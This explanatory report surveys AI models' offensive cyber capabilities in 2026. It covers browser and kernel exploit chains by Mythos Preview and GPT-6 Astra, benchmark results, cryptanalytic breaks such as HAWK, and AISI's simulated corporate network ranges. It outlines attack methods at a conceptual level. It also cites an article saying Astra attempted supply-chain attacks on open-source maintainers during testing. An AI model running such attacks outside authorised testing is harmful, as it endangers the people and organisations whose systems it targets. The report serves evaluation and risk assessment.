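The organisers paid a total of $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, or about $27,600 each, but many of the targets were new AI products that few people had studied for long. The top three teams took 65% of the money, and *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, by STAR Labs, lists only five researchers on its second-placed team. Two entrants withdrew their attacks on Firefox on the first day. Childs gives no reason, but a late patch can ruin an entry, and Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws that spring while testing Mythos Preview. The AI testing may therefore have led Mozilla to patch the flaws these entrants relied on, though this is a guess.

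Brokers who resell exploits to governments offer much more, because the product's maker isn't told about the flaw and the exploit keeps working. In 2024 one of them, Crowdfense, advertised up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, though actual sale prices are secret.

Development times for exploits are harder to find than prices. In one case, Ian Beer of Google's Project Zero spent about six months of 2020, or roughly 1,000 working hours, alone on an exploit that could take over any iPhone within Wi-Fi range without the owner touching anything. Beer was already one of the best iPhone researchers in the world.

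### Mythos Preview's chains

According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic's biggest worry about Mythos Preview was that it could turn flaws into partial exploits and then combine those into complete attacks. The model did more of this on its own for some targets than for others.

In several browsers, the model found and combined the flaws it needed to read and write memory, without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more serious. One let a hostile website read a visitor's data from another site, such as a bank. Another added a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation, so an attacker could write to the operating system's kernel when someone visited a web page. Carlini and colleagues also mention a chain of four flaws that escaped two sandboxes. In one place they describe a browser-sandbox escape as autonomous, but they don't make clear whether this was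 the chain they had helped with. The cautious reading is that the model completed the first stage alone and built the full chain with the researchers.

On Linux, Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen attacks, each chaining two to four flaws, that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues report no human help with these. The model also found many kernel flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layers of defence prevented it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans.

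It did take over a FreeBSD file server remotely, after several hours of scanning and with no help beyond the initial request. An older model, Opus 4.6, had needed human guidance to exploit the same flaw. But the server was easier to attack than it sounds, because FreeBSD doesn't randomize its kernel's location in memory and the compiler's check for overwritten data happened not to cover the faulty code.

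The model also found firmware flaws that gave Anthropic full control of smartphones, and exploit chains that raised a user's privileges on closed-source desktop operating systems. Anthropic hasn't said what access to the phones these attacks needed, which matters because taking control of a phone you physically have is far easier than doing it remotely through a text message.

Mythos Preview failed to break out of a virtual machine, a kind of attack that earned a top prize in Berlin. It found a flaw that let a virtual machine corrupt the memory of the computer running it, but it couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit. The software it attacked was written mostly in a language designed to prevent memory errors and may have been harder or easier to break than ESXi, the target in Berlin, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable.

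Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an exploit tedious from ones that impose a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to weaken, because a model can work through tedious steps in bulk. This seems right, but the distinction isn't always clear. They count randomizing the kernel's memory layout as a hard barrier, yet Mythos Preview's Linux exploit chains got past it by using an extra flaw to learn the layout. A barrier that only requires attackers to find one more flaw gives less protection once flaws are easy to find.

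The speed comparison is an informal estimate from expert penetration testers, who told Anthropic that exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Few penetration testers write browser or kernel exploits for a living, so a contestant from Berlin might have given a much lower estimate. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

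### GPT-6 Astra and the browser

In most AI-assisted research of this kind, a person points the model to a promising part of the program, shares ideas and stops it from pursuing dead ends. OpenAI barred its experts from doing any of this when they tested Astra, though they could supervise it for safety and check its results. Astra got a goal, the target's source code and builds, standard tools such as debuggers, and access to the web. It could also run up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the problem in parallel.

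After 29 hours, Astra had chained together previously unknown flaws to break out of the browser's sandbox. When the browser opened a prepared HTML file, the attacker could run commands on the computer. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the production version's mitigations. They asked Astra to adapt its chain to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

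Astra therefore got past the protections that had been missing in less than half the time it had taken to build the original chain. The experts did contribute by recognising that the first success didn't count. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra had noticed this.

In the second test, Astra started as an ordinary user on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws into a chain, but wrote in the system card two days later that Astra had found several flaws and used only one in the final exploit. If the system card is right, the kernel result is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit a new flaw, but not that it can chain several together.

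Judging by the prizes at Berlin, the browser result is also the more impressive of the two, since a browser sandbox escape was worth about six times as much as the first Windows privilege escalation. OpenAI is withholding the names of both products while users may still be running unpatched versions, so we can't tell which prizes Astra's exploits would have earned.

The 41 hours are elapsed time. If all 64 subagents had worked throughout, the total would be about 2,600 agent-hours, more than twice the time Beer spent on the iPhone. OpenAI doesn't say how many were running or what the work cost. But an attacker in a hurry will care only about the 41 hours, and 64 browser researchers would be extremely difficult to hire.

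Parallel work helps a surprising amount with an exploit chain. Suppose a chain has four stages and each attempt at a stage succeeds 10% of the time. A single run that tries each stage once will complete the chain one time in 10,000. But if each stage can be tested alone, with the earlier ones assumed to have succeeded, an attacker with a private copy of the browser can retry each stage until it works, which takes about 40 attempts in total on average. Human teams can divide the work the same way, but they can't make 40 attempts overnight.

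OpenAI's report describes "several" long evaluations on real targets but gives results for only two. We don't know how many times Astra tried either target, or whether it failed against others, so the results show what Astra can do but not how often it would succeed.

### Why OpenAI called Astra "Critical"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened systems on its own or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

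OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, citing the browser and kernel exploits and the model's benchmark results. OpenAI's wording closely follows the first test.

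The weak point in that argument is the word "many", because the two published tests cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench adds some breadth, with 22 challenges built around language runtimes, programs that read files, and proxies that control outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of them, made up of four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 file readers and one of the three proxies. Sol broke one challenge. All but one of the flaws in the benchmark were zero-days, but the targets were single components that OpenAI normally surrounds with further layers of protection.

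Browsers and kernels are among the best-defended software that ordinary people use, so a model that can break both can presumably break many less protected products. A literal reader could still say that OpenAI hadn't shown exploits in many hardened systems, but the rating decides which safeguards a model needs, so it makes sense to apply it before the evidence is complete.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular tested Astra on a much wider range of targets. *FrontierCyber* describes Irregular's benchmark of real phones, routers, databases, browsers and online services. Each challenge sets the model's starting access and its goal, such as reading the messages on a phone, and a successful attack reveals a hidden string. No flaws are planted, and the model gets no hint about where to look. But some challenges deliberately use an old version with a known flaw, so not every success involves a zero-day.

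| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which can happen because the difficulty labels are estimates. Irregular assigns them before any model runs, when nobody knows the solution or even whether one exists. It considers factors such as the programming language, how readable the code is, how closely people have already examined it, and how many flaws the attack will probably need. For a phone, it starts with the estimate for the closest comparable software and multiplies it to allow for the device and the goal.

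Sol's results suggest that these predictions were poor, at least for models. Its success rate rose only slightly with predicted difficulty across the first three bands. Some features that make a target hard for people, such as unreadable code, may matter less to a model. Chance could also explain Astra's reversal. Irregular doesn't give the sizes of the three lower bands, but its percentages fit roughly 90 to 120 medium challenges and 45 to 95 hard ones. With samples of that size, a gap of nine points or more would appear by chance at least a fifth of the time.

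Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, but this result is similarly uncertain because there were only seven. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8^7). The result is good evidence that Astra couldn't solve such challenges reliably, but not that it could never solve one.

Irregular describes three of Astra's successes. In the most serious, Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and used it to run code with the database server's privileges. The exploit worked on several versions, including the latest. An attacker would only need network access to the server.

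In the second case, Astra used a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox.

On the third target, an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to change or delete them too. This breaks one of the phone's rules and could matter to someone whose bank sends codes by text, but the victim must first install the app and give it access to the messages. The exploit is far less powerful than the iPhone exploits that brokers pay millions for.

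FrontierCyber includes some challenges closer to these attacks. In one type, the model can only send a message to the phone and must gain control that survives a restart. Irregular reports that one model tried to use an incoming message to activate the phone's voice assistant. It also reports that in another mobile challenge, an unnamed model combined several flaws to reach private information.

### Do the two reports conflict?

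OpenAI reported a successful attack on the stable release of a hardened browser, while Irregular reported none on "fully hardened" targets. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, warns against conflating the two results, and the conditions were very different.

| Attack | Protections | Time | Attempts | Expert help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
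| Mythos Preview, web page to kernel | All on, according to Anthropic | Not published | Not published | Researchers helped extend the first exploit |
| Mythos Preview, Linux user to full control | All on, according to Anthropic | Not published | Not published | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD server from outside | Standard, but two common ones absent | Several hours | Hundreds of files scanned | None after the request |
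| GPT-6 Astra, browser | Some missing, then the stable release | 29 hours, then 12 more | Not published; up to 64 subagents | No ideas; experts spotted the missing protections |
| GPT-6 Astra, operating system | Hardened configuration, details withheld | Within 12 hours | Not published; up to 64 subagents | No ideas |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierCyber | Varied by challenge | Not published | Not published | No hints |

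The sources use "hardened" in different senses. Carlini and colleagues state that all the exploits they discuss ran on fully hardened systems. But they explain two Linux exploits for old flaws in detail, and both require a permission that they say most hardened machines disable. OpenAI also called its browser target hardened, and its experts had to correct the first build. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" in its report on Astra, but evidently doesn't apply the phrase to a browser without its content sandbox. If the phrase means a complete product with every protection on, the stable browser release in OpenAI's test should qualify.

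Differences in effort and access could explain the disagreement, though different definitions alone may not. OpenAI gave Astra source code, the web, very high reasoning effort and dozens of helpers for a day or more. Irregular kept Astra off the public internet, and some FrontierCyber targets are closed products with no source code available. An attack that takes 41 hours under OpenAI's conditions could easily exceed the budget for one of 226 challenges.

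The two reports also measure different things. One success shows that an attack is possible, even if attempts on other targets fail. Irregular's results are better evidence of how widely the skill applies. If Astra could routinely defeat many kinds of fully protected products, we would expect at least one such success in a benchmark this large, though that depends on how many of the challenges were fully hardened. The most plausible reading of both reports is that Astra could break some hardened targets if given source code and a lot of computing power, but was not yet reliable against such targets in general.

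A useful next test would be to run Astra on the seven Elite challenges with the budget OpenAI used. Success would mean that Irregular's result mostly reflected limited effort, while failure would be much stronger evidence of a missing skill than the current score of zero.

### The elite tier in December 2026

Several models newer than Astra had appeared by December. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws and describes as a major leap in security research (*GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI, 5 November). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulated corporate network Zero Energy in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. None of these models seems to have a published result on the Elite challenges or a published browser chain like Astra's.

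Irregular compares models' FrontierCyber scores only if the models ran on the same version of the benchmark at the same time, because flaws become public and protections change. If a December model solved a challenge that Astra had failed in September, it might have used a flaw disclosed in October.

On the public evidence, the best models could do some of the work once limited to top exploit researchers, but not all of it. They could go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system overnight. At least one model had also used a web page to break through a current browser into the computer running it, the kind of attack that earns six-figure prizes at Pwn2Own. Humans were still behind all the published cases of silently taking over a stranger's phone or escaping a well-defended virtual machine. Since the most recent detailed tests were three months old and the models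 had kept improving, it would not be surprising if a model had already done one of these in private.

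## Why skill differs between web, memory, cryptographic and hardware attacks

Most browser and kernel exploits corrupt memory, and models improved at them fast in 2026. We can't infer from this how good models are at tricking a shop's website into paying a refund, recovering a secret key or making a chip skip a password check. These attacks require different knowledge and equipment, and they differ in how an attacker learns whether an attempt worked.

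One explanation is that models do best when a computer can quickly check success and there are many published examples to learn from. Developers can use both in training, and a model attempting an attack can keep trying until the check passes. This would make models strong at common web flaws and memory corruption, and weaker at flaws that depend on someone's intentions and at attacks on physical devices. The evidence roughly fits this explanation, but cryptography complicates it.

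### Web flaws and what the owner meant

A web attacker needs little more than an internet connection and a good understanding of how websites handle requests. In an injection attack, the site mixes a visitor's text with its own commands, so the visitor can add a command. The attacker can usually confirm that the attack works within seconds, for example by injecting a command that makes the database pause and timing the reply. XBOW's validators used checks of this kind.

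Flaws in business logic give no clear signal such as a crash. Suppose a shop sends a £10 voucher with every first order, and a customer can cancel the order and keep the voucher. Every request works as programmed, so whether this is a flaw depends on what the shop meant to forbid. The model has to infer that from help pages, prices and the names of form fields. Published examples are also less useful, because every shop has its own rules.

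A model can test the rule that nobody may keep a voucher from a cancelled order as easily as it can test for an injection flaw, once someone has written the rule down. Apache's experience supports this, since written threat models kept Mythos 5 from reporting deliberate design decisions as flaws. The main difficulty therefore seems to be knowing the rule. But the claim that models are weak here rests largely on the opinions of people in the security industry, including HackerOne's co-founder, rather than measured scores.

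### Why crashes help, and what safer languages change

Memory corruption requires much more specialised knowledge, but the attacker can do nearly all the work on a private copy of the program. A crash is unusually useful because it is evidence of partial success: the input reached the faulty code, and the attacker can use a sanitizer or debugger to find where the program went wrong. The attacker can then progress towards full control in stages like those that ExploitBench scores, and a model that doesn't reach full control can still check how far it got.

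Languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent much of this progression. They check each access to a list, and a program that tries to read past the end stops with an error instead of touching adjacent memory. An attacker may still crash a server this way but usually can't go further. The remaining targets are logic errors, sections where the programmer switched the checks off, and the software the program runs on. JavaScript also doesn't let a web page write outside its own lists, so browser attackers look for flaws in the engine that runs it.

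In DARPA's challenge, ordinary fuzzing found most of the planted flaws in C but few of those in Java, where the finalists' models helped most. Fuzzers rely heavily on crashes to reveal flaws, while a model can also read what the code is supposed to do. Safer languages may therefore hold back older tools more than models. Flaws in those languages are still less useful to an attacker, because fewer of them lead to control of the machine.

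### Smart contracts, where the score is money

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically. Attackers can copy the blockchain's state to their own computer, rehearse a theft there and see exactly how much they would have gained. The rehearsal is close to a real attack, and few other targets give such clear feedback. Blockchain was among the AI teams' strongest domains at NeuroGrid.

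In Anthropic's SCONE-bench benchmark, a model tries to find a flaw in a smart contract and steal its funds in a local simulation. Cheng and colleagues updated it in May 2026 with 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after every tested model's training data ended. Each model had eight attempts, and the researchers converted its takings to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model.

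The dollar totals exaggerate how fast skill is growing. Cheng and colleagues report that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months among models since Opus 4.5, which would multiply it by about 145,000 in a year. A few rich contracts can dominate the total, so a model that breaks one more of them may double its revenue while improving only slightly. The score of 12 out of 12 is better evidence of skill, but it leaves the benchmark little room to measure further progress. Every contract in the test also had a flaw worth money, whereas a thief has to find such contracts among many sound ones.

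### Ways to defeat encryption without breaking it

Most practical attacks on encryption exploit a mistake in how a programmer used the cipher, rather than a weakness in the cipher itself. The software may skip a check or reuse a number that it should use only once. The wolfSSL certificate flaw was a mistake of this kind in deployed software. Finding such a mistake is much like finding any other flaw in code.

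Side channels are another way around a sound cipher. A chip's running time or power use may vary slightly with the secret key, so an attacker who measures either carefully can work out the key. The calculations are easy to automate, but someone has to take the measurements.

Breaking a cipher's mathematics is rarer and potentially much worse, because every product that uses the cipher becomes vulnerable at once. Success on historical ciphers, including old letters in code, is very weak evidence of a threat to modern encryption. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) points out that several earlier tests of language models used toy ciphers such as Vigenère, which people had already broken in the 19th century.

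One cryptography benchmark has 191 tasks, mostly based on schemes that lost in competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. The model writes an attack program, which must then break fresh copies of the scheme with new secrets. If the attack only has to answer a yes-or-no question, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which random guessing would achieve about once in 800 tests.

The five models each broke between 32 and 42 of 49 cryptographic schemes that people had already broken, with Mythos 5 breaking the most. When a model failed, it had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time turning it into a working program. None of the models broke SIKE, which human researchers had broken with an attack that ran in an hour on a laptop but relied on difficult mathematics.

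The other 142 schemes were much harder to break. The models broke 14 at full strength, but ten of these had bugs in the sample code, two had gaps in their specifications, and only two had flaws in the design itself. In SpoC, a cipher for small devices, two models independently found the same mistake in the handling of empty messages, which exposed the whole key after two requests. In KINDI, Mythos 5 exploited an error in the published security proof. Both attacks seem to be new, and neither scheme became a standard.

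Perfect automatic checking produced few design breaks, perhaps partly because many of these schemes have no practical attack to find. The feedback is also all or nothing. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit gives output as meaningless as one with every bit wrong, so the model can't tell when it is close. Cryptographers get around this by attacking weakened versions and strengthening them step by step. Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes by genuine analysis in their easiest weakened versions, but only about eight in their hardest.

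In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026), agents proposed and tested attacks before a person reviewed them. This process found failures in eight published constructions, including an electronic voting protocol, and found no attack on three others. Each failure was in what the designers had built on top of a hard mathematical problem, not in the problem itself.

### HAWK and seven-round AES

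The most consequential break was of HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of NIST's review over two years. Its security depends on the difficulty of recognising a known lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, after someone has disguised it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a previously unused symmetry in the lattice that speeds up the search. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervisor, a theoretical computer scientist but not a lattice expert, gave mostly organisational advice.

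For HAWK-256, a small version, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The published program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Larger versions remain impractical to attack. When Anthropic describes the attack as halving HAWK's key strength, it is referring to how the number of operations grows with key size. For HAWK-512, *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) gives a drop from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to 81. No deployed system used HAWK. Its designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026).

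Nobody knows how many hours the experts spent on HAWK over two years, so their effort can't be compared directly with the model's 60 hours. According to a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the attack uses well-known tools, applied more thoroughly than before. Cryptography has few specialists and many schemes, so a model that can read the literature without tiring has a large advantage. Even so, leading cryptographers would have been glad to publish the result.

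In the other headline result, Mythos Preview improved an existing attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. The model removed a step in which the attacker had to try 256 guesses, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs encryptions of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take over a quadrillion years to produce at a billion per second. Aumasson suggests that the more significant finding may be that the model found nothing stronger, let alone an attack on full AES.

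Mythos Preview developed its AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, because nobody can run it. By contrast, anyone can check the model's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, by running it. That attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas earlier attacks on those 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The full LEA cipher is unaffected.

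### The lattice result of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on module lattices, the structured lattices behind two new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that false rumours had already spread that AI had broken RSA, an older and very widely used system. A practical attack on ML-KEM would be extremely serious, because Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support it and about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses it.

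This attack is nowhere near practical. The standards build their lattices from k components, each of size n. Cryptographers had believed that the number of operations needed for an attack grew exponentially with n. For fixed k, the new algorithm needs a number that grows only as n^(c·log n), where c is a constant, which is far slower than exponential growth once n is very large. But the standards keep n at 256 and add security by raising k, which increases the exponent. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, puts the number far above 2^1000 quantum operations for even the smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still out of reach.

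The panel expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to the new encryption. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

A model found this attack even though no computer could test it by running it. Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The original explanation should therefore cover proofs that a machine can check, as well as attacks it can run. It should also be narrowed to favor checks that show partial progress, because a check that reports only complete success gives little guidance along the way.

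### Industrial equipment and the Dragos contest

Factories, power stations and waterworks use small industrial computers to open valves and start motors. Many of these computers accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network, so operating the equipment can be easier than taking over an ordinary office computer. Causing a particular kind of damage is harder, because the attacker must understand the physical process and its safety systems. As with business logic, network traffic alone may not reveal which operations are unsafe.

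The security firm Dragos runs a 48-hour contest on industrial systems. More than 1,000 teams entered in October 2025, including CAI, the agent that led the AI teams at NeuroGrid a few weeks later. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), written by CAI's developers, reports that the agent was in first place after seven hours and finished sixth. It solved 32 of 34 challenges, and the top three teams each solved 33.

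CAI's developers say it reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams, but one of those teams was very slow, and CAI was only 3% faster than the quickest. The developers stopped CAI after 24 hours, but this can't have lowered its score much, since it had only two challenges left and nobody solved one of them. Hint penalties may better explain why CAI finished sixth. It took every hint available, and before the deductions it was level with the teams in fourth and fifth.

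People fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted the flags and gave it occasional guidance. Most of the contest involved examining logs, recorded network traffic and programs, which is more a defender's work than an attacker's. CAI solved three of the four hardware challenges but failed the hardest one, even with human help. It ran on ordinary computers, so for these challenges it evidently worked on files rather than physical devices.

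By autumn 2026, AI agents were controlling real equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models in an isolated laboratory at Booz Allen met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical machinery. Starting from a compromised system at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes a report in which Claude helped with attacks on controllers of a type used by water utilities. All of this impressive work was done through a network connection.

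### Attacks that need a workbench

Some attacks require physical access to the device. In voltage glitching, a form of fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to cause an error, such as accepting a wrong password. The voltage, timing and length of the disturbance must all be right, and random testing can lead to thousands of failed attempts.

Researchers from the test-equipment company Keysight automated this search with a system called GlitchLab. Laskov (2026), in *Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds*, reports that GlitchLab got a practice board to accept a wrong password in 34 to 142 seconds and produced errors suitable for recovering an AES key in about three to five seconds. Laskov credits an optimiser and doesn't mention a language model. Still, the result shows that the search is no longer the slow part once a computer can trigger the glitch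 and read the reply.

Preparing the device is the slow part. On a commercial product, someone has to open the case, find the right power line, often remove components, and attach probes, and a mistake can destroy the only sample. Radio attacks also require someone to place an antenna near the target, but once the signal is recorded, decoding it is ordinary computer work. Models are already very good at reading firmware, the software stored inside a device, but a person may have to extract it from the chip first.

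### Which differences shrank in 2026

AI skill at memory corruption attacks improved most, as the exploit benchmarks and Astra's browser attack showed, and this greatly narrowed the gap with ordinary web flaws. Skill at cryptographic attacks also improved quickly. Anthropic says that a year earlier its models couldn't analyse even the most basic ciphers.

Progress on industrial systems came a few months later. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated plant, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). There is much less evidence of progress on business logic, and almost none that language models can do the manual part of a hardware attack.

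| Family | Strongest result | Best human comparison | Main obstacle | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | XBOW solved 85% of 104 new challenges in 28 minutes | A principal tester solved as many in 40 hours | Inferring what the owner meant to forbid | August 2024 |
| Memory corruption | Astra escaped a current browser's sandbox | No direct test; a browser sandbox escape won $175,000 at Pwn2Own | Several layers of protection | September 2026 |
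| Smart contracts | Mythos Preview exploited 12 of 12 | Human thieves had exploited all 12 first | Finding contracts worth attacking | May 2026 |
| Cryptography | Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, which its designers withdrew | HAWK had survived two years of expert review | Little feedback short of success | July 2026 |
| Industrial control | Models met all objectives in eight laboratory scenarios | None there; CAI came sixth at Dragos in 2025 | Understanding the physical process | October 2026 |
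| Chips and radio | GlitchLab's optimiser bypassed a password check in 34 to 142 seconds | None | Preparing the device by hand | September 2026 |

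## Breaking into whole networks

The first machine an intruder compromises is usually only a starting point, and moving through the rest of the network takes different skills from writing exploits.

An intruder who has broken into an office computer starts by finding out which other machines on the network respond, what software they run and who has administrator rights on them. Many companies manage their Windows computers through Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of accounts and permissions. It groups accounts and machines into domains, and servers called domain controllers check the logins. Whoever controls a domain's main administrator account controls nearly everything in the domain. The intruder therefore moves from machine to machine, collecting passwords or the scrambled copies of them that Windows stores, until one belongs to an administrator.

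A competent professional could do most of these steps. The attack is difficult because there are so many of them and the attacker has to work out the order. A password found in the second hour might be useless until the ninth, when the attacker discovers the server that accepts it. Many leads go nowhere, and the attacker has to decide when to give up on one. A model can fail at this for reasons that have little to do with hacking, as Claude did with the animated aquarium in 2025. A short contest puzzle would probably never have revealed that failure.

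Attackers can also benefit from each other's work. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. A company that only partly cleans up after one break-in may therefore make the next one cheaper.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first large range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network, and a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours, but this estimate isn't based on timing people on the range.

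In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Since the three full runs were 32 steps each, the seven failed runs averaged about 18, so a typical failure came after the halfway point.

Small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect over a path this long. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one 96.3% of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten.

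A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a gap that large between the two versions would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if they were equally good. The results on Cooling Tower, a simulated plant, are better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, while the first version never did. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had warned against taking the first version's failure as a sign of weakness with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computers in the range.

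GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, AISI reports. Models that anyone can download did much worse. GLM-5.2, which cost an estimated $46 per run, kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost only $1.19 per run but didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. AISI couldn't tell from these results whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

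Both ranges had no defenders and tested whether a model could follow a long route that the designers had planted. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got in. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, produced similar results that June. Its agents exploited real web flaws, moved through internal networks and found some flaws that weren't part of the benchmark. But they missed hidden entry points, their results varied a lot between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in.

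In an authorised test, AISI also had several models attack a real system, its own cloud platform. One of them found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. The attack chained five independent steps, and AISI says finding it cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and doubted that a routine review would have uncovered it. This is only one case, but nobody had planted the route, and the platform's operators had missed it.

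### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to know whether a model could find a way through a network whose designers had worked through the likely threats and had not planted a route.

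The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate Active Directory installations, for corporate, management and research systems, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Administrators work from a dedicated computer, so their credentials are harder to steal from an ordinary one. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. The models started on a computer with network access but no login to any of the domains. Their goal was to obtain the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator account, and with it control of that domain's Windows systems.

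AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The newer model solved the range in a little over a third of the older one's time and at about 40% of the cost. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model took just over five hours, but its median time was almost three times as long.

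A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in twelve out of twelve attempts about one time in twenty, so the perfect score doesn't prove that this model always succeeds. Even 78% would be higher than the 60% that the better version of Mythos Preview achieved on The Last Ones, a range that AISI considers significantly easier.

The institute had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" its toughest tests the first time it ran them.

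### "Original and experimental security research"

AISI gave the models only the objective. On earlier ranges, models had mostly applied known techniques, such as running a standard tool or trying a stolen password on another machine. On Zero Energy, both Astra models carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They guessed how a protected service might behave, designed experiments to check, and combined what they had learned from different systems. When they needed a tool that didn't exist or didn't work, they built or repaired one. The work drew on network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals.

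AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before, partly because a model that can finish a range by a planted route has little reason to do research. But the design of Zero Energy can't fully explain the behaviour, because Sol did far worse on the same network. According to Thesis9, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so the 12 to 0 result may overstate the gap in underlying skill.

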